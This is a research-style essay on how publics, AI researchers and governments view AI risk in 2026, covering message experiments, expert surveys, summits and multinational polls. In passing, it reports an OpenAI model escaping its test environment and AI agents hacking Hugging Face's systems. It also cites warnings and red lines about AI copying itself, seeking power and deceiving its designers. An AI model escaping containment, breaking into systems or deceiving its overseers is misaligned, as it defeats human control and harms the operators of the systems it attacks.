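The focus groups suggest one way to connect the findings. If people see a threatened job as a private problem, a speech can convince them that politicians should act without giving them a reason to sign. The messenger may also matter, because Battiston and colleagues presented their texts as political speeches, while Trippenbach and colleagues tested single messages. The studies were also a year apart, and news about AI and work increased greatly in that time.

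Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech did raise willingness to sign, by 6.7 points. Battiston and colleagues looked at a dozen subgroups, so this result could be luck, but the same age group also responded most to jobs in the Seismic test.

Their experiment can't show whether extinction would have done any worse, because none of the speeches mentioned it. A fourth speech about extinction, with a matching petition, would have supplied the comparison. The evidence that jobs mobilise people better than extinction therefore comes from a ranking, because the study that measured real signatures covered only jobs.

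### Both messages in one script

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script in favour of AI safety rules. The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to catastrophic risks, and ended with regulation. This was the nearest thing to a test of both messages in 2026, but it combined them in one script instead of comparing them.

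In the first round, the message about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

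They also began to mention films, including *2001*, *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such stories make an AI takeover seem like a problem for superheroes. But people in these groups took the danger more seriously even as they named the films. The new script had mentioned Hollywood and science fiction, so it may have prompted them to bring up the films. The real incident was probably the main thing that persuaded them.

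Engagious gives no figures, did not randomly assign the scripts, and changed other parts of the text between rounds. Everyone heard about jobs before catastrophe, so nobody knows whether the order helped. The groups do suggest that extinction may have come last in October 2025 because campaigners could then cite expert predictions but nothing like the Hugging Face incident. The ranking might be different if the test were repeated now.

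### From the danger to the remedy

Entman's account of framing implies that a message about jobs should lead people to favour different remedies from a message about extinction. The experiments only partly support this. Battiston and colleagues offered participants nine policies, and all three speeches slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. Reading any speech may simply have made people tick more boxes. The clearest difference was in support for a tax on firms that use robots, which was higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one.

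Surveys that ask only about jobs find clearer preferences. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) reports that in March 2026, 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI job losses by making sure there were new jobs, while 17% preferred giving people money. To pay for a programme, 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27% chose a tax on fortunes above $50 million. Blue Rose Research also tested more than a thousand political videos by how much they raised support for Democrats, and videos attacking the winners from AI did better than those on other topics. One of them promised a guaranteed job, health care and housing at the expense of corporations and billionaires. Viewers may have responded more to those promises, or to the attack on billionaires, than to fear of AI.

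Different dangers can also lead people to support the same remedy. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked American voters when AI companies should face major fines. Support was 70% if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Loss of control drew about as much support as harm to a teenager when the question described a specific incident with someone to blame. Support fell to 43% for a chatbot that gave a student wrong answers, so people were not just approving every fine.

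Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best evidence that people's preferences about AI rules depend on what the AI is used for. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented rules for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. They randomly varied whether each rule favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether it was national or international. People preferred safety in all three areas. They had no clear preference between governments and companies for the workplace, but wanted governments in charge for policing and warfare. Their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about extinction, so it is a guess that this preference would extend to a treaty on extinction risk.

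Trippenbach and colleagues hope that the remedies will overlap. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which might also guard against more dangerous systems. They concede that the anger could just as well lead to age limits for chatbots. Participants in the first round of Engagious groups supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is some encouragement. If that holds more widely, campaigners may not need to convince people that extinction is a risk to win support for rules meant to prevent it.

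In the table below, "measured" means researchers varied the message or subject and compared the answers. "Approval only" means they asked whether people approved of a remedy, without such a comparison, and "inferred" means the link rests on argument.

| Subject of the message | Remedy | Link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Some action by politicians | Measured | Up 6.7 points after the pessimistic speech (Battiston and colleagues) |
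| Lost jobs | Tax on firms that use robots | Measured | Higher after the pessimistic speech than the optimistic one (Battiston and colleagues) |
| Lost jobs | New jobs rather than cash | Approval only | 54% against 17% (Blue Rose Research) |
| Lost jobs | Employers must report layoffs due to AI | Approval only | 76% in favour (Toscano and Stone) |
| AI in the workplace | Rules by governments or by companies | Measured | No clear preference (Lundgren and Tallberg) |
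| AI in warfare | Government control and international rules | Measured | Preferred to company control and national rules (Lundgren and Tallberg) |
| Teenage suicide | Major fines for AI companies | Approval only | 70% in favour (Toscano and Stone) |
| Rogue AI system | Major fines for AI companies | Approval only | 69% in favour (Toscano and Stone) |
| Extinction or catastrophe | Federal agency to regulate AI | Measured | Higher after all three articles in the Oxford experiment |
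| Extinction or catastrophe | Six-month pause | Measured | Highest after the fearful article in the Oxford experiment |
| Extinction or catastrophe | Off switch and limits on chip exports | Inferred | Support did not depend on worry about catastrophe (Engagious) |
| Extinction or catastrophe | International treaty | Inferred | Nearest result is for warfare (Lundgren and Tallberg) |
| Harm to children | Audits and tests that also catch catastrophic risks | Inferred | Argument from overlapping remedies (Trippenbach and colleagues) |

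## What researchers and governments think, country by country

The experiments on messages recruited mostly members of the public. Researchers and officials have more influence over AI, and researchers, at least, tend to see it differently. The clearest comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), for which Pew asked both groups in the United States the same questions. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a probability panel in August 2024, and between August and October it surveyed 1,013 US-based experts drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, including some on policy and ethics.

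| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
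| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | About 60% |

Experts and the public disagree mainly about work and about AI's benefits. Experts are as worried as the public about misinformation and bias, and similar majorities of both groups want more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The share of experts who expect AI to improve how people work and the share who expect it to reduce the number of jobs add up to more than 100%, so some experts expect both.

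### Knowledge, gain and selection

One explanation for the gap is that experts know more. Their answers about truck drivers support this. If experts were simply more cheerful about AI, they would not have been more likely than the public to expect fewer such jobs (62% against 33%). But knowing how to train a model doesn't help anyone predict wages, so expertise in AI is a weaker reason to trust the experts on the economy as a whole.

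Another possible explanation is that experts gain more from AI. Demand for their skills has grown with the industry, and three-quarters expect AI to benefit them. Where experts work also seems to matter. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies. This could mean that being paid by a company shapes experts' opinions, or that people who distrust companies avoid working for them.

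The experts may also have been optimists before they entered the field, since few people spend a career on something they expect to do harm. McClain and colleagues did not weight the expert sample and warn that it represents only those who replied.

Selection by gender explains only a small part of the gap between experts and the public. The field is mostly male, and men are more optimistic than women in both groups. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%. Female experts were three times as likely to be optimistic as women in general.

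A single survey can't separate the effects of knowledge, gain and selection, but surveying students before and after they enter the field would help. "Optimism" may also be too simple a word for what experts feel. Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

### Expected speed and expected catastrophe

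The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has also compared experts' forecasts with the public's. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

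The public therefore worries more about AI while expecting less of it. This makes sense if people are reacting more to what AI already does, or to who controls it, than to what it might become. The panel's median expert, in turn, expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

The institute's figures for the risk of catastrophe are lower than those usually quoted in the debate. In late spring 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a disaster that killed at least a tenth of the world's population. The median expert said 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. Both groups' estimates roughly doubled when the institute told them to assume rapid progress.

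Such numbers are easy to misreport, as the institute itself did with earlier results from the panel. It had asked experts what share of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that AI most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario, and its report first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the error, as a comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP* records. The predicted share of panellists can be very different from the probability. A person who is 90% sure that progress will be slow, and who thinks nearly everyone will recognise it, might predict that 10% of panellists will choose "rapid". Someone who is certain of slow progress but expects a confused panel could give the same answer.

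*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much more alarming expert figures. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts from various countries rated 24 risks. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual, and five of them more than 10% even with practical precautions. But a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, while the institute's 0.3% refers to the death of 800 million people, so the two results don't contradict each other.

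### AI Impacts and the 10% figure

The best-known expert estimates of extinction risk come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers published in leading AI journals and conferences four times since 2016. The October 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 68% thought good outcomes from machines able to outperform people were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that 68% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

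In one question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kestin and Soares report that the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median had doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Researchers had probably become somewhat more worried, but nowhere near twice as worried. Respondents favour round numbers, so a small shift in answers can double the median. If 49% of them answer 10% or more and everyone else answers 5% or less, the median is 5%. If another 2% move up to 10%, the median becomes 10%. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached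 that figure.

These answers also predate the events of 2026, including the July incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Researchers' views do not amount to a call to stop AI development. In 2024, 34% of those surveyed said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, while 34% chose a slower pace and 29% the current one. The share that wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

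A newer but very small poll may point to a shift. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same poll, but puts the share in favour of slowing or stopping at more than half. With so few respondents, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random. Playtech also reports that most respondents saw the main dangers in how people would use AI, and that almost half expected its long-term effect on humanity to be good.

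### Who did not answer, and what came first

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 survey, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. This low response rate makes the results hard to generalise. In the survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or higher. If everyone who didn't reply would have put it below 10%, the share among everyone invited would be about 5%. If they would all have put it at 10% or higher, the share would be about 95%. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey alone can't show where the true share falls between them.

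AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written before the group published the 2024 results, argues that worried researchers did not inflate the figures much. The group mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in its 2023 invitation, paid people to take part, and found that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The strongest evidence is that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, since they are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn about the subject. This is a good defence of the 5%, though it can't show how those who ignored the invitation would have answered.

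Question order is a separate problem, because earlier questions can prime respondents. AI Impacts asked a random half of its respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction. But the main question on extinction or disempowerment came near the end for everyone, after they had all come across the idea of an extremely bad outcome, so nobody knows how they would have answered if it had come first.

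Wording also makes a large difference elsewhere in the survey. In 2024 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2098. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents have no settled forecast.

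The sample probably also underrepresents people who work in the industry, because frontier companies publish less than they used to. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research has published with twelve current and former employees of leading laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees largely through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative, so the interviews can't make up for the staff missing from the sample.

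### Asian and North American researchers

In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. The question was about timing, so the difference doesn't show which group was more afraid.

In 2023 the Asian-educated group again expected such machines sooner, and AI Impacts reports that this time the group also gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. Researchers in this group were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, so the survey's estimates of risk might have been slightly higher if everyone had answered.

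This result doesn't fit the common view that people in the West worry about AI more than people in Asia do, at least among researchers. But the groups are very broad. "Asia" includes Iran, India and Japan, and someone who took a first degree in Beijing and now works in California counts as Asian. The result therefore can't replace a survey of researchers working in China.

### What worries researchers most

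A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% may still worry mostly about other things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey that a team at University College London sent to nearly 100,000 researchers with AI papers online in the summer of 2024. The questionnaire was only in English, and about a quarter of the respondents who named a country worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China.

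The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. One respondent dismissed the idea of a rogue system like HAL or Skynet and worried instead about how people would deploy "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

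O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. It partly is, but the figure depends on how finely they divided the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 10.4%, about as much as malicious use. If the categories for harmful or careless uses of AI were also combined, they would total nearly 25% and still lead by a wide margin.

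The open-ended question also measures something different from the probability estimates AI Impacts collects. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals. Researchers, like the public, may name one risk first, rate another as most concerning when asked about it, and consider a third most likely.

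When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to choose from a list of possible harms, the top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public had chosen the same three in an official survey in 2023. But 36% of the public in that survey thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. The researchers came from 92 countries, but the team found no major differences when it looked at the British researchers separately.

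AI Impacts criticises this survey for its low response rate, which it puts at 4%, counting only the answers analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%, counting everyone who began the questionnaire. Both rates are low, but the two teams chose their samples and questions very differently, so it is reassuring that both found misinformation ranked well above catastrophe among researchers' concerns.

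### What the summits put first

No survey appears to have asked officials in China, India, Britain and the United States the same questions about AI risk. Their public speeches and declarations are poor evidence of what they believe. A minister may stress a danger to justify a new agency, or play it down to attract a data centre. A joint declaration, such as those from the summits that began at Bletchley, contains only what every signatory would accept.

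South Korea and Britain hosted the second global AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the *Seoul Declaration*, ten countries and the European Union ranked innovation and inclusion equally with safety as goals. The most concrete results still concerned extreme risks. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. In a separate statement, which China did not sign, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised that AI systems might evade human oversight.

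France, with India as co-chair, called the next meeting the AI Action Summit. At the summit, held in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement that stressed wider access to AI, its effects on work and its environmental cost. The United States and Britain declined to sign, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and had too little about national security.

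India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. It organised the programme around "people, planet and progress". One of the seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, inclusion, science and access to computing power.

Over little more than two years, the official emphasis moved from catastrophic risk towards access and growth. The host largely sets the agenda, and the hosts changed from a rich country with a new AI safety institute to a developing country of 1.4 billion people, so the shift does not show that governments had stopped believing in the risk.

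### What Chinese officials and scientists say

Chinese officials have discussed loss of control openly and fairly often. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, the government called for AI to remain under human control at all times and insisted that every country has an equal right to develop and use it. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

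The most explicit official text is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024. It warns that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. This scenario is close to the premise of *The Terminator*. The second version, issued a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

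Several of China's best-known scientists have publicly warned about the dangers of AI. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In March 2024 they and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, met in Beijing with Western colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The group proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and deceiving its designers.

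These documents show that people in China also talk about losing control of AI, but not how common the concern is there. A handful of eminent signatories is not a representative sample of Chinese researchers, and only about 300 respondents to the University College London survey, or 8%, worked in China. Official warnings can also serve other purposes. A call for worldwide human control supports China's claim to a leading role in writing the rules, and it requires China to give up little while other countries have the most advanced models. But a standards committee has less to gain from propaganda than a president does, and companies may have to follow what it writes.

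### Development first

Even in China, loss of control is a lower priority than growth. In its 2017 national AI plan, the government aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is meant to spread AI through industry, health care and public services within a few years. India's government think tank adopted the slogan "AI for All" in its 2018 strategy and chose health, farming, education, cities and transport as priorities.

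Part of the reason is that the alternative to AI differs from place to place. In London, the alternative to a program that reads chest X-rays is a radiologist, but in a rural Indian district there may be nobody to read the X-ray at all. The same error rate could make the program a bad choice in London and a good one in the Indian district.

A government's view of AI risk also depends on how much power it has over the technology. Most countries in Asia and Africa have no company that trains the most capable models. Their governments can regulate how hospitals and banks use AI, but they would have had no say in how a system that escaped control in a Californian laboratory was built. Many also fear being excluded. American limits on chip exports have made access to computing power a diplomatic issue, and rules that slow everyone down can look like a way for those in the lead to stay there. In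 July 2024 more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese resolution at the United Nations that called for helping developing countries build up their own AI.

Japan also puts development first, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Its 2025 AI law is mainly a plan to promote research and use, and contains no fines. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, combines support for industry with duties for makers of high-impact systems.

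The public language of Western governments has moved in the same direction. Within days of the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on crime and national security, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

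## What publics around the world said in 2026

The usual baseline for worldwide opinion on AI is the 2019 World Risk Poll, which Gallup carried out for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Interviewers asked roughly 150,000 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In East Asia 11% expected mostly harm, compared with 47% in North America and 49% in Latin America. East Asians were already unusually hopeful three years before ChatGPT appeared, and pessimism was as common in Latin America as in richer North America.

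The 2019 question described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions, which is closer to *The Terminator* than to the software most people now use. Gallup changed this definition for its 2026 poll. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025. Most of them took "AI" to mean chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them. Gallup therefore defined AI by its uses, such as writing text or making pictures, and named tools familiar in each country. If a country's answers changed between 2019 and 2026, the new definition could be part of the reason.

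### Jobs and mixed feelings in Pew's survey

Pew's survey is the most fully documented of 2026. It covered 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May, according to Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026). Pew took its US results from two separate surveys, of 5,119 adults in February and 3,488 in June. The US brings the total to 37 "countries", which include the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

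Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries surveyed, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years than to increase it. People could also answer that AI would not make much difference, or that they were not sure. Across countries, the median shares were 46% for fewer jobs, 9% for more jobs and 25% not sure, according to Search Engine Journal's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*. The shares expecting fewer jobs were highest in Australia and South Korea, at 76% each, followed by the United States at 71%.

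Pew also compared 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones, which included Bangladesh and Kenya as well as Malaysia and Mexico. It did not survey any of the world's poorest countries.

| Country median | High-income | Middle-income |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22% | 34% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
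| More concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |

Part of the gap on jobs comes from differences in how many people were unsure. Without those people, the shares expecting fewer jobs become about 71% and 55%, and the difference falls from 19 points to 16. These figures are rough because the medians for different answers may come from different countries. Most of the gap would probably remain if everyone had an opinion, provided the undecided split the way the others did.

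On Pew's question, people in middle-income countries were less likely than people in rich ones to be mainly concerned about AI. Surprisingly, they were no more likely to be mainly excited. These answers suggest that the developing world is less worried about AI, rather than hopeful about it as many headlines say.

Across all 37 countries, a median of 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center reports that Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. In South Korea, 21% were mainly excited and 18% mainly concerned, but Pew presumably treated so small a difference as a tie.

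Expecting AI to cut jobs does not always go with being mainly concerned about it. Three-quarters of South Koreans expect job losses, a higher share than in almost any other country, but 61% are equally concerned and excited. Age differences also show this. In several countries, including France, India and Sweden, young adults are more likely than older ones to expect job losses, but in 15 countries people aged 50 and over are more likely to be mainly concerned about AI.

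### What changed since 2025

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reported that the median share more concerned than excited was 34% in 2025. This is not directly comparable with the 37% of 2026, because the 2025 survey covered a different set of countries, 25 in all. Comparing results within countries that Pew surveyed in both years is sounder. The share rose by 9 points in Sweden, 8 in Poland, 7 in the Netherlands, 6 in Hungary and 4 in Australia, and was fairly stable in the United States.

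The change in Sweden was largely among young people. The share of Swedes under 35 who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 24% in 2025 to 45% in 2026, while the share among those aged 50 and over rose from 36% to 43%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a 21-point rise, even though subgroups in a national survey contain only a few hundred people. Young people have also become more worried in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

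### Gallup's hopeful majorities

Six days after Pew published its results, newspapers reported findings that seemed to show the opposite. Gallup and Microsoft had surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of 37 countries, and positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in every country except Egypt, Palestine and the United States. On average, 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, according to Cave's New York Times article *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*.

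Gallup also asked whether AI would mostly help or harm people in the respondent's country, and whether it would make the respondent's own daily life better or worse. Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a Mexican newspaper report, gives some of the results. On both questions, 93% answered positively in China, 91% in Vietnam and 69% in Israel. Singaporeans were slightly more hopeful for themselves (83%) than for their country (77%).

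The same difference appears across the survey. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to benefit their country. Similarly, one Briton in Gallup's trial interviews said they were not very worried for themselves but did worry about jobs for people starting their careers.

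Press accounts disagree about the American result. Cave writes that only 36% of Americans saw AI as mostly helpful rather than harmful, while Crónica reports that 36% gave a negative answer about AI's effect on the country. Cave's version fits the rest of the survey better, because Americans' most common feelings about AI were negative and they topped Gallup's ranking of the most concerned. But Crónica is probably right that the figure belongs to the question about the country. If so, headlines that compare it with the "over 90%" of Chinese and Vietnamese who expect better daily lives mix two questions, though this makes little difference because both countries scored above 90% on each.

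Another figure is almost certainly wrong. Gault (2026) writes in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that a median of 43% of people use AI daily. Only 46% do in Singapore, where people are unusually keen on AI, and 23% do in the United States. Cave reports that a median of 57% have never tried AI, which leaves 43% who have used it at least once.

The percentages also exclude people who had not heard of AI, because Gallup did not ask them the questions on attitudes. In the median country, 81% had heard of AI, so about a fifth of the sample was excluded, but in Malawi only 12% had heard of it. If Gallup interviewed 1,000 Malawians, only about 120 answered the attitude questions, which gives a margin of error of at least 9 points. Those 120 are also likely to be better educated and more often online than other Malawians.

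Microsoft sells AI products and has an obvious interest in news that the world likes them. However, the trial interviews reasonably explain Gallup's choice of questions, and Gallup did not hide the unflattering American result. The 37 countries are an early part of a survey of about 140, due in January 2027, and the overall results may change as Gallup adds the rest. Gault quotes Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, who called worry about AI "a uniquely Western phenomenon" but had not yet seen results from France or Germany.

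Gallup also found that the places least hopeful about AI's effects were not always the most worried. The seven most worried countries were the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, New Zealand, Malta and the Netherlands. The least hopeful places included the United States, but also Afghanistan, Malawi, Bangladesh, Egypt and Palestine.

### Nervousness about products in the Ipsos survey

The polling company Ipsos asks in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI make people nervous, and separately whether they make them excited. On average 50% were nervous and 51% excited. In Britain 62% were nervous and 29% excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). In Japan the figures were 31% and 47%.

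Britons and Japanese are both less excited than average, but they differ widely in nervousness. Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as anxious English-speaking countries. British excitement fell by 8 points in a year. The worldwide average for nervousness has hardly moved. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, put it at 52% in 2025.

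British pessimism is mostly about the country, as in Gallup's results. Of the Britons Ipsos surveyed, 56% expected AI to make the job market worse over the next three to five years and 14% expected it to make the job market better. Only 22% thought AI was likely to replace them in their own job within five years, compared with a 32-country average of 35%, so fear for their own jobs can't be what sets Britons apart.

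Ipsos' wording also focuses on things people buy and use. Someone nervous about a bank's automated loan decisions and someone who fears for human survival could both agree that AI products make them nervous. Ipsos relies largely on online panels, which usually over-represent city dwellers in poorer countries.

### How Pew found concern and Gallup found optimism

Gallup and Pew each surveyed 37 countries, but not the same ones. Gallup included China and Vietnam, the two most hopeful countries in its results, and Pew surveyed neither. Half of the countries in Pew's comparison by income were rich, including Australia, Greece, Italy and Poland, where concern is high.

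The choice of countries explains only part of the disagreement. Pew also surveyed at least nine of the countries where Gallup found more positive than negative feelings: Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Singapore, Nigeria, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Bangladesh. Pew did not find more people mainly excited than mainly concerned in any of them. Brazilians did not change their minds between two polls in the same year, so the questions must account for much of the difference.

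Pew asks people to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement in a single answer. In trial interviews, Gallup asked whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried" and found that people resisted choosing. One Indian said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but he was also uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that AI would kill people because it knew their weaknesses. Gallup therefore asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion.

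Pew's and Gallup's questions could produce opposite headlines about the same people. Suppose that in a town of 100, 40 people are more worried than excited about AI, and 30 of those 40 are also curious about it. Another 40 are equally worried and excited, and the last 20 are excited but not worried. Pew would report that 40% were mainly concerned and only 20% mainly excited. Gallup would count 80 people with a negative feeling and 90 with a positive one, which would place the town among the optimistic countries.

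If the 30 curious people in the town did not count as having a positive feeling, only 60 would, and the negative side would lead by 20. Curiosity was the most common emotion in the real survey, according to Gallup's chief executive, Jon Clifton, in GZERO Media's *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US*. It is a friendlier reaction than indifference or disgust, but people can also be curious about things they consider dangerous. A breakdown that excluded curiosity would show how many of the 34 countries still lean towards happiness and excitement.

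The two surveys can be compared most closely in the United States, where their results nearly agree. Cave reports that 68% of Americans who used AI daily were worried, as were 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used it. Overall, then, about three-quarters of Americans told Gallup they were worried. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 37% were equally both, so 89% were at least as concerned as excited.

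Elsewhere the difference is harder to explain. Pew's medians for "more concerned" and "equally" add up to about 78%, while Gallup's average for people who felt worried, sad or angry was 41%. Gallup asked about feelings separately, which should produce more negative answers, because people can report a negative feeling without giving up a positive one. Several things may explain why its figure was lower. "Concerned" is a milder word than "worried", and some people who chose Pew's middle answer may not feel strongly either way. Gallup also left out people who had never heard of AI, and its average includes countries such as China. No published comparison shows how much each of these matters.

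Other studies that ask about hope and fear separately also find that both are common. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 68% of people in a 47-country study were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both. Worry was the dominant emotion in many advanced economies and optimism in emerging ones. Pew and Gallup disagree about which feeling is more common in most countries, but all of these surveys rank countries in a fairly similar order, with the United States and several other rich Western countries near the worried end.

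### The results by region

None of the pollsters designed a survey to represent whole regions, so the table gives results for particular countries. "Positive" and "negative" in the last column describe the balance of opinion on whether AI will make society better or worse. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports these results, which come from a 15-country poll by the British research firm Public First.

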